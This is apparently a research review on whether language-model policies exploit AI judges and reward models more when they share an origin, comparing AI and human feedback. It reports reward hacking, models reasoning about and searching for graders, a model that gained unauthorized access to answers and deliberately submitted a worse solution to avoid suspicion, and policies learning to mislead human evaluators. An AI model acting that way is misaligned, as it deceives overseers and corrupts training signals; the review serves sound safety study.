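|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Average of other models' measured behavior | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Averaging several models' answers removes some noise, which may explain part of the lead in the third row. But in a comparison without that advantage, a model's answers about itself still correlated with its own behavior only 0.02 more strongly than with other models' behavior. Larger models were better at predicting AI behavior in general, but no better at identifying how their own behavior differed from that of other models.

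The fourth row suggests why a related model may have little to exploit. Conditions that provoke reward hacking in one model mostly provoke it in others, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 10% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model. On some tests of agents following company policies, the share was as high as 97%, but self-prediction was weak there too. The models in those tests read only the opening of a long interaction, which may have made prediction unusually hard.

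The models also estimated that they would do something harmful 15 percentage points less often than AI agents in general. A policy predicting a related grader might avoid this self-favoring bias, because it would be predicting another system's behavior.

Other apparent successes have simpler explanations. Some researchers have had models predict labels computed from their own internal activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) showed that simple classifiers could predict these labels at least as well using only the input text's initial representation. In one task with three possible labels, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time and a classifier 57%. Similarly, if a judge's preference for headings is predictable from the answer's text, any capable model could learn to predict it, even one unrelated to the judge.

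High agreement between models could also hide a real advantage in self-prediction. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Both kinds of classifier did about equally well on a standard evaluation. The researchers suspect this is because models often succeed and fail on the same questions, so another model's activations are nearly as informative.

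Some evidence suggests that models can detect unusual internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named a concept inserted into their activations about 20% of the time under the best conditions. This ability is unreliable, and detecting an inserted concept is very different from predicting which of two essays the model would prefer.

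### What resemblance could provide without introspection

These studies make it doubtful that current models have much privileged knowledge of their own behavior. They don't settle whether a related grader is easier to predict, because a policy can be right about its grader when the two have similar habits, even if it can't inspect those habits.

A policy that is a close copy of the grader could also predict the grader's verdict by judging its own draft. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, defines introspection as a process more reliable than any an outsider could run with the same or less computation. Judging its own draft probably wouldn't qualify, because an outsider with a copy of the model could run the same judgment. The policy could still use this method to predict the verdict, whether or not it counts as introspection.

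The judge's consistency limits how well this method can work. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, so an exact copy that judged each pair once would have predicted only about 74% of them. Judging each pair several times and taking the most common verdict should help with an inconsistent judge.

The copy also has to judge under conditions similar to the grader's, but a policy usually can't read its grader's instructions. A change of instructions reversed GPT-4o's length bias, so a copy that guessed the wrong instructions could pad its answers when it should have shortened them. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar problem when they tried to predict a model's behavior by running the same model on newly generated scenarios. The correlation between its behavior in those scenarios and in the real evaluations was only 0.14.

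Simulation also doesn't reveal which verdicts are mistaken. As in the leap-year example, a copy that shares the judge's false belief has no reason to exploit it, so simulation would mostly help a model exploit errors of style.

### A direct test with an unrelated grader

The closest thing to a direct test is a small check in the appendix of *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write plans for getting the best outcome under simulated regulations, such as rules on insider trading. Gemini 3 Flash read each plan, matched it to a hidden list of actions, and scored the result. Training led the model to rediscover about 61% of the loopholes that real regulators later closed.

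The researchers wanted to know whether the policy was exploiting the rules or only Gemini's preferences. They took 441 pairs of plans written for identical prompts, where one plan had scored points and the other hadn't, and asked the policy model which would score higher. It was right in 53.7% of 882 attempts, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second. The model chose the first plan about 62% of the time, so position bias explains much of its above-chance accuracy when the successful plan came first.

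So a policy can improve its score by trial and error even if it can barely predict its grader when asked. But the check provides little evidence about whether a shared origin makes a grader easier to predict, because Qwen and Gemini come from different developers and no related grader was available for comparison. The hidden list of actions would also have made prediction difficult for any model. The pairs tested whether the model could predict which plan scored higher, not whether it could tell when the grader had made a mistake.

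That last difference can be large. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 84% of the time. A policy that always predicts a win for the better answer will get 84% of the verdicts right but predict none of the judge's errors.

No study appears to have compared how well a model predicts AI graders' errors with how well it predicts human raters' errors. Such a comparison would show whether a policy can foresee its grader's errors better under AI feedback than under human feedback. Without it, any claimed difference in p between the two kinds of grader is a guess.

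Researchers could adapt the method in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI agent to find odd behaviors in models and identify their causes by editing prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behavior, and the models improved on new behaviors and on prompts from a new source. Karvonen and colleagues don't attribute this improvement to the models having privileged access to their own workings.

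The same kind of edit would work on graded answers. Researchers could remove the headings from an answer, or add an invented citation, and measure how the scores change under a copy of the policy, an unrelated judge and a group of people. The policy would predict each change. If it predicted its copy's mistakes better than those of an equally accurate unrelated judge, its similarity to the copy would be a plausible reason. The human scores would provide the missing comparison with people.

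### Learning about a grader from documents

A policy may know its grader's weaknesses from reading about them, even if it doesn't resemble the grader. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, built a model that acted on such knowledge. The researchers invented 52 reward-model biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate and to Python code that breaks the language's usual naming convention. They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages.

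In the first stage, the model learned from artificial documents, including research abstracts and company memos, that described all 52 biases as real. In the second, the researchers trained it to exploit 47 of them, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases. They held out the other five and removed examples where any of them could have applied.

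Reading the documents did not noticeably increase exploitation. After the second stage, however, the model exploited the five held-out biases more often as well, although nothing had rewarded it for doing so. It also acted on biases that appeared only in its prompt. In one test, the prompt included a news article claiming that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, and the model put an unnecessary code block in its answer to a question about solar panels.

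Trial and error alone couldn't have produced this result, because the trained model used a stated fact about the grader to exploit an error it had never been rewarded for exploiting. A single report of a new bias could therefore be enough for a model to exploit it.

The researchers chose the objective and trained the model to pursue it, using dozens of different biases that all pointed to the same general rule, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a model. It also doesn't show that a model can work out a grader's errors by itself, because the documents stated them. The five held-out biases tested whether the model would act on beliefs the researchers had supplied.

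In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and found that the result depended on the training method. They used direct preference optimization to train one model on pairs of answers, one that exploited many biases and one that exploited few. This model went on to exploit the held-out biases, but a model trained only to imitate the high-scoring answers did not. The contrast between high and low scores may have made the general rule easier to learn, but they didn't test this.

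The replication also found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read documents describing the biases, which suggests a link between the two. But in the original model, the same feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so it isn't specific to reward models.

A model that learns about graders' biases from documents has no obvious reason to predict a related grader better than an unrelated one. A Llama policy could learn from a published study of Gemini's biases as easily as from one about Llama's. People have also written far more about human bias than about the biases of AI judges, so documents could make human raters easier to predict than AI judges. Documents about a particular judge could still help a policy if its developer used that judge in training and the policy could tell which judge it was.

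### Models that reason about their graders

Some models think about grading during training without being told to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that o3 reasoned more and more about how tasks were scored or monitored during a stretch of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. This happened in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. The trend also appeared in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. The model also became more likely to search its working environment for a grader.

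In one case the model speculated that "maybe the dataset's scoring uses LLM to evaluate believability". A policy that games its training would have to reason in much the same way to exploit an AI judge. But the model's guesses about what was rewarded became more varied during training, and they weren't always correct. For example, a model could recognize an alignment test and still conclude that it rewarded obeying dangerous instructions.

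Højmark and colleagues extended their planted-belief experiment on o3 to coding styles that the grader and other authorities supposedly preferred. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later reinforcement learning checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more. The effect changed comparatively little during training when the documents left out the grader and gave other authorities conflicting preferences. Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on reward hacking similarly raised its average shift toward the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

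Models don't always reveal this reasoning, so counting mentions of a grader will miss some cases. In another set of tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5 reasons about being graded at significant rates, sometimes without putting it into words.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a related trend, in which a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions during capabilities training. Like planted documents, these hints give the model information about what the grader rewards. There is much stronger evidence that models act on such information than that they can work it out themselves.

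Højmark and colleagues recount a case from an Anthropic system card in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This comes closer to unaided prediction, because the model predicted for itself how a reviewer would react. The prediction was plausible, but it required only ordinary knowledge of what makes reviewers suspicious, which a model could apply equally well to a human or an unrelated AI grader.

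## Training a policy against a relative, a stranger or itself

A policy could find a related grader easier to exploit even if it can't predict the grader's verdicts, because the two may share blind spots. The direct test is to train policies against related and unrelated graders and compare the damage. Three studies come close to this, but in each the graders also differ in other ways.

### A model that grades its own answers

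Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own judgments. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math questions and judged them without a reference solution. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. On 1,319 test questions, the share of its own answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

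Since the judge's parameters changed along with the policy's, the judge might have become more lenient. Zhou checked this by having a frozen copy of the original judge grade answers to 128 of the test questions. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before, so padding doesn't explain the increase. They were neatly laid out and contained arithmetic mistakes. When Zhou ran the same training with rewards for correct answers, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the actual accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

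### Whether the same answers fool other judges

Zhou then showed the answers to four judges not used in the training. The table gives the share of wrong answers each judge accepted. The last column divides the rise in that share by the largest possible rise, since a judge that already accepts most wrong answers has little room to get worse.

| Judge | Relation to the policy | Before | After | Rise (points) | Share of possible rise |
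|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Itself | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | Larger relative | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | Larger relative | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Unrelated | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unrelated | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 | 17% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, so part of what the policy learned works on judges in general. There is only weak evidence that the rest is specific to the Qwen family. It looks that way when the increases are measured in percentage points, but Gemma started at 76.4%, which limited how far it could rise. As a share of the possible rise, Gemma's increase was larger than that of either of the larger Qwen judges. Only Llama was notably resistant, and one judge is not enough to establish a family effect. The starting levels don't show a family pattern either, since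 Gemma accepted more of Qwen's wrong answers than Qwen did.

Results with other policies are also evidence against a strong family effect. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. Gemma's acceptance of its own wrong answers rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. When Qwen3-4B graded the answers from two of the three affected runs, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 35% to 62% and 64%, so acceptance rose about as much with a stranger as the judge as with Gemma itself. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 48% of Qwen's, so models don't always favor their own wrong answers.

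In these tests, the policies had trained only on their own verdicts. Zhou also trained Qwen3-4B against the Llama judge. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy ended at 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across three runs, compared with 0.61 when Qwen judged itself. Most of the stranger's apparent advantage probably existed before training, since the judges' initial error rates imply starting gaps of about 0.26 for Llama and 0.44 for Qwen. By this estimate, training added 0.14 to the gap with the Llama judge and 0.17 when Qwen judged itself, which is not a clear difference.

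Zhou also trained the policy against a panel of one judge from each of the three families, rewarding an answer only if all three accepted it. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B wasn't on the panel, but its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 56% to 85%, more than when the policy trained on Qwen3-14B's own verdicts. Training against several families may push a policy toward the errors that fool most judges.

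The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than the judge's model family. In a programming test, a small Qwen policy wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge picked the best. With strict instructions, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate was 0.59 when the policy judged its own programs, 0.52 with Gemma as the judge and 0.38 with Qwen3-8B. With Llama, the gap was −0.11 under strict instructions and 0.72 under lenient ones.

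### How the policy's accuracy limits the gap

If a is the policy's accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m is the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap is largest, at 1 − a, when the judge accepts everything (f = 1 and m = 0). Qwen3-4B was right about 20% of the time when it answered without showing its reasoning, so its gap could be at most about 0.8. Training it on its own verdicts brought the gap to 0.735. When Zhou let the policy reason first, it was 84% accurate on a similar test, which limited the gap to 0.16, and the gap reached only 0.09.

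A pass/fail judge can't greatly overrate a policy that is nearly always right, because the pass rate can't exceed 100%. This limit applies whether or not the judge is related to the policy, although a harsh judge can still underrate it. The limit doesn't apply to graded scores, because padding can still raise the score of a correct answer.

### Why committing to an answer first works

Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first. A judge that recomputes after seeing the policy's answer tends to arrive at that answer, but one that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Answering first also helped the Llama judge, which then accepted only 3.5% of Qwen's wrong answers.

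Under this rule, a shared origin matters only if the judge repeats the policy's mistakes. Zhou used the same model as policy and judge, but the two almost never made the same mistake, because the judge could reason at length and the policy could not. If both could reason equally well, their errors would probably overlap much more, and an unrelated judge might be safer. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

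The method also works as a training reward. In Zhou's version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and across three runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This reward requires a final answer that a program can match exactly and a judge that can solve the problem. In the programming test, committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

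### Qwen policies against three families of judges

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* used judges that stayed frozen throughout training. It trained Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on grade-school math against judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge answered yes or no to whether a solution's final answer was correct, and the reward came from the probabilities it gave to those two replies. The study measures exploitation by the fooled fraction:

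fooled fraction = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

where f₀ and f are the shares of wrong answers that the judge accepts before and during training. This is the same calculation as the last column of the previous table. The next table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, which began with an accuracy of 33%. AUC is the probability that, before training, the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

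| Judge | AUC | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 9% |

The policy fooled its relative less than it fooled the other two judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But that judge was also the most accurate of the three, and more accurate judges were generally fooled less. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69.

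The small policy, however, fooled the two 3-billion-parameter judges equally, even though the Qwen judge was clearly more accurate and should have been harder to fool. Sharing a model family with the policy could have cancelled out the benefit of that accuracy. But the Qwen judge was harder for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy to fool, with a fooled fraction of 0.65 compared with 0.80 for the Llama judge.

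Comparing judges of similar accuracy is more informative. Qwen 3B, Llama 8B and OLMo 7B have nearly the same AUC, and so do the three judges at the bottom of the table. In both groups, the Qwen judge's fooled fraction was about 0.14 higher than the Llama judge's and slightly lower than the OLMo judge's. If sharing an origin with the policy made judges much easier to exploit, the Qwen judge should have had the highest fooled fraction in each group. It seems more likely that Llama judges are harder to fool, which also fits Zhou's table. But every policy in this study was a Qwen model, so it's unclear whether Llama judges are harder for all policies to fool or only for unrelated ones. Each combination also had only two to four runs.

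The study also had Llama 3.2 3B regrade wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. For answers that had fooled the larger Qwen judges, the fractions ranged from 0.07 to 0.36. The exploits were therefore fairly specific, but no second Qwen judge regraded the same answers, so it isn't clear whether they were specific to the Qwen family or to the individual judge.

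A policy may also come to resemble an unrelated judge during training. Policies trained against Llama 3.2 3B often stopped marking their final answers in the format they had learned and instead wrote "The answer is:", a phrase common in Llama outputs. This could happen if the judge favors familiar text. But some policies trained against other judges, including Qwen2.5 7B, also dropped the format, so the evidence is only suggestive.

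A policy can severely exploit a judge from a different model family. In the earlier study of reasoning judges, the policy that exploited its judge most effectively was a Llama model trained against a Qwen judge.

### A reward model from another branch of the family

For learned reward models, the best evidence suggests that sharing an origin with the policy helps. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with PPO against 17 reward models. The table compares reward models built from different starting models but trained with the same learning rate and for one pass through the same preference data. The last two columns show average scores on general benchmarks, where the policy scored 54.1 before PPO.

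| Reward model's starting model | Preference data | Reward model's benchmark score | Best of 16 answers | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu SFT (two runs) | Tulu | 59.1 and 60.0 | 53.0 and 53.6 | 60.3 and 59.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama Instruct (two runs) | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 and 72.9 | 55.7 and 56.4 | 55.8 and 54.5 |

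Policies improved by 5.4 to 6.3 points when trained against reward models built from their own starting model, but by only 0.4 to 2.3 points when trained against reward models built from Llama Instruct. A difference in accuracy can't explain this, because the Llama Instruct reward models were more accurate on the benchmark.

However, Llama Instruct and Tulu are closely related, since both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model and use the same tokenizer. The comparison also rests on only three runs with Llama Instruct. Two reward models that came from Tulu but were trained on a different set of prompts also produced weaker policies, which scored 57.0 and 58.5, so a mismatch in prompts matters too.

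The benchmark scores also don't show whether the weaker policies exploited their reward models or simply learned less from them. In best-of-16 selection, which uses answers from the untrained policy, the reward models built from Llama Instruct did slightly better than the others, so their problems appeared only once training changed the answers. The trained policy may have produced answers on which these reward models make more errors. Alternatively, their scores may have had a different spread, which would change how strongly the KL penalty restrained the policy. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker penalty and found the same disadvantage, but they don't report how the rewards changed during training.

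The same study found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own starting model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they were trained on. As with self-preference in AI judges, this bias would have no effect on training if it gave every answer from the policy the same bonus.

### When the judge changes with the policy

A model that trains on its own verdicts faces a further problem if its updates also change the judge. Suppose a policy π and a judge with score r share the parameters θ. The gradient of the average score then has two parts:

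∇E[r] = E[r × ∇log π] + E[∇r]

The first part makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second raises the scores of answers the model already writes, whether or not they are good. With a frozen judge, the second part is zero.

This is probably why Command R7B became worse at following instructions when Dash and colleagues trained its two roles together without safeguards. They also tried using a frozen copy of the starting model as a separate judge. After 200 steps, the policy's instruction-following score was 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. The unrelated judges gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b raised the score to 82.4% and 84.0%, but these judges were also much better at the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an unrelated judge.

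Dash and colleagues got shared parameters to work to some extent. They trained the judge on labeled examples and on recent answers from the policy, took several votes on each requirement, and penalized approval of items in answers that had failed the overall check. With these safeguards, the model reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured the effect of a changing judge more directly. Llama 3.1 8B judged its own answers in a safety task, and GPT-5 supplied the gold labels. The researchers flipped some of Llama's verdicts to lower its initial agreement with GPT-5. They gave two copies of Llama the same first update, then froze the judge for one copy and let it change for the other. The table shows how far answer quality fell between the first and third rounds.

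| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Changing judge | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

Training used a DPO-style method, which doesn't directly reward the judge for leniency. The judge got worse as a side effect of updates meant to change the answers. Zhu and colleagues show mathematically that a single update can have this effect when bad labels push the shared parameters in a direction that harms judging.

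The side effect can also be beneficial. With no flipped verdicts, Llama 3.1 8B's agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8% to 91.1% over three rounds, and its answer quality from 89.9% to 92.2%. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B started with 71.8% agreement, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. A model that starts as a good judge may therefore improve at both judging and answering, while a less reliable judge can get worse at both.

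In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with each round of self-rewarding. This is less reassuring than it may seem, because the reward in their proof is the log-probability the model gives its own answer, an extreme form of the preference for familiar text. Their measure of a poor start is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer. It equals 4 for a model that gives its top answer a 25% chance and 1, the best possible value, for a model that is certain. The measure depends on confidence and not on correctness, so a model that was wrongly certain that 1900 was a leap year would still get a 1 on that question.

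### How to separate origin from accuracy

To isolate the effect of a common origin, researchers would need policies and judges from at least two families, with every policy trained against every judge. These invented fooled fractions show why:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Policy B | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The related pairs average 0.70 and the unrelated pairs 0.60, so a common origin adds 0.10. Judge A is easier to fool, but it appears once in each average, so this does not affect the difference. A study with only policy A would have measured an effect of 0.30, and one with only policy B an effect of −0.10. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* has this limitation because all its policies are Qwen models.

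*BAITBENCH* (2026) applied similar reasoning to fixed outputs. Claude and GPT judges decided whether AI agents had exploited shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. The researchers measured the gap between the two judges on agents from other model families, then how much that gap changed on agents from each judge's own family. The gap changed by 0.8 percentage points for Claude and 2.5 for GPT, and both confidence intervals included zero. On some tasks, though, both judges flagged almost every run, which left little room for favoritism.

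The cancellation also becomes unreliable when a judge accepts nearly everything, as OLMo 2 1B did. Choosing judges of equal accuracy, measured on answers from a third model family, would help. Matching them on the policy's own answers could hide the effect, because a related judge may be less accurate on those answers.

A stricter design would vary only the pretraining run, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with their T5 models. The policy would come from one of those runs, and researchers would compare a grader from the same run with graders from the others. To study the effect of shared data, they would also have to vary the pretraining text. The graders would have to be frozen and given identical instructions, and the gold label would have to come from an answer key or another source unrelated to the models.

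Adding a second policy family to an existing experimental design takes little computing, unlike pretraining new models. All the experiments in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* took about 67 hours on a single A100, a data-center chip released in 2020.

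## AI feedback and human feedback compared

AI judges and people both make systematic errors that training can exploit, but no experiment has directly measured which of them creates more divergent episodes. AI judges look clearly worse on some biases, such as favoring flattering answers. But the larger difference may be between people who score answers themselves and any automatic grader used in their place.

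### What "human feedback" contains

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's choices between answers usually scores the policy's outputs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model makes those choices instead of people, or scores the outputs directly. The two methods expose the policy to different errors.

| What scores the answers during training | Errors that can reach the policy |
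|---|---|
| People | The raters' own |
| Reward model fitted to human choices | The raters', plus errors from the fitting and from the model underneath |
| Reward model fitted to an AI judge's choices | The judge's, plus errors from the fitting and from the model underneath |
| AI judge | The judge's own |

The pretrained model that a reward model is built on can strongly affect its scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied 10 leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest. Across 27 positive prompts like this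 one, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed on 27 negative prompts, such as ones asking for the worst thing ever. The pretrained models' own word probabilities differed in the same way.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models using the same data and settings. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a Qwen-based reward model still differed from both.

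The human choices were the same in each case, so they can't explain the difference. A Llama policy trained against a Llama-based reward model would start out favoring the words that the reward model scores highly, even though its developer would call the feedback human. However, one-word answers are very different from what reward models ordinarily grade, and neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake.

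### The same answers shown to people and AI judges

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how people, four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs of answers. In each pair, a language model had rewritten one answer to exaggerate its length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and their majority vote was taken as the human preference.

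The AI judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about 50%. A policy would therefore gain from flattery if the AI judges rated it, but not, on average, if these people did. The AI judges also differed sharply from people on length and vagueness. The reward models responded to flattery much as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The reward models disagreed with the majority only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked lists too.

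The flattery result probably overstates people's resistance to flattery, because the raters read praise for someone else's opinion. Users who read praise for their own opinion may be easier to please.

Across all five features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. People disagree with each other almost as often. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a study of simulated feedback, a single rater disagreed with the majority of three others 34% of the time, although that study used different answers.

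Other comparisons suggest that AI judges share some biases with people but not others. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a study in which AI judges penalized expressions of uncertainty and people did not. That bias would create divergent episodes whenever an honest answer has to include "I'm not sure". But *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway people as well as AI judges. Replacing an AI judge with people therefore wouldn't remove the reward for inventing sources, something an aligned policy would never do.

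### Policies trained on each kind of feedback

In the best-known comparison of the two methods, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 policies against reward models fitted to either human choices or those of PaLM 2 Large. People then compared the policies' outputs with each other and with outputs from the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
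|---|---|---|
| AI feedback beat the starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback beat the starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback beat human feedback | 50% | 52% |

On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, raters judged 88% of replies harmless after training with AI feedback and 76% after training with human feedback, compared with 64% before either.

The reward models trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels were all built from the same small PaLM 2 model as the policies, so the experiment compares only the sources of the labels. Equal win rates don't imply that the two policies exploited their reward models equally. Raters who are fooled by a response count it as good, so this design can't detect errors that people and PaLM 2 share. Both trained policies wrote longer answers than the starting policy, but they still beat it after a correction for length.

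Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model and letting a small PaLM 2 judge score answers directly. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge. The researchers suggest that fitting a reward model loses some of the judge's information, and that the reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. In the dialogue task, the judge was the same checkpoint the policy started from, and the trained policy still beat the starting one 66% of the time. So training can work even when the judge is identical to the starting policy, at least in a run of that length.

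*AlpacaFarm* comes closest to comparing overoptimization under human and AI feedback. The researchers collected labels on 10,000 instructions from 16 crowd workers and, separately, from GPT-4 with a single prompt. They fitted reward models to each set of labels and optimized a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy against them. As optimization continued, the policies' win rates rose and then fell with human labels but didn't fall with GPT-4's.

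This could mean AI feedback is harder to exploit. GPT-4's labels were much more consistent than people's. A fresh label differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time for GPT-4 and 35% of the time for people. Using 13 different simulated annotators and flipping a quarter of the labels made the simulated labels noisier, and overoptimization appeared. Noise averages out when each score is generated anew, but a reward model fitted once to noisy labels can turn some of that noise into fixed errors, which a policy can then exploit.

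GPT-4 also evaluated the policies trained on its own labels, so a policy that learned to exploit a bias in GPT-4's judgments would have won more often. GPT-4's evaluation put the best of 1,024 answers well ahead of PPO. With human labels and human evaluation, however, PPO won 55% of comparisons against a fixed model and the best of 1,024 won 51%.

Later work often mixes the two kinds of feedback. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a hybrid method that other researchers developed because AI feedback had made answers more harmless but sometimes less correct. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports two agreement rates for each preference-labeling method: 75% and 63% for AI alone, 81% and 76% for people without AI tools, and 93% and 84% for people guiding an AI that could retrieve similar examples. As developers adopt such methods,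 it becomes harder to classify a reward model as based on human or AI feedback.

### Can training exploit people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a policy's mistakes harder for people to catch. The policy answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers in one task, and wrote programs in the other. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to check a program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

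| Task and training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model fitted to this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points overall, while correctness barely changed. The trained policy defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Automatic graders gave all the scores during training, so the policy learned from them how to write errors that people also missed.

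Other researchers later examined the code and argued that the setup was unrealistic. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500, so the policy usually lacked the text it needed to find the right answer. The reward models were given the question and the argument but none of the passage. When the critics repeated the experiment with the general reward model, they used a newer policy, let it reason first, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy then rose along with the reward.

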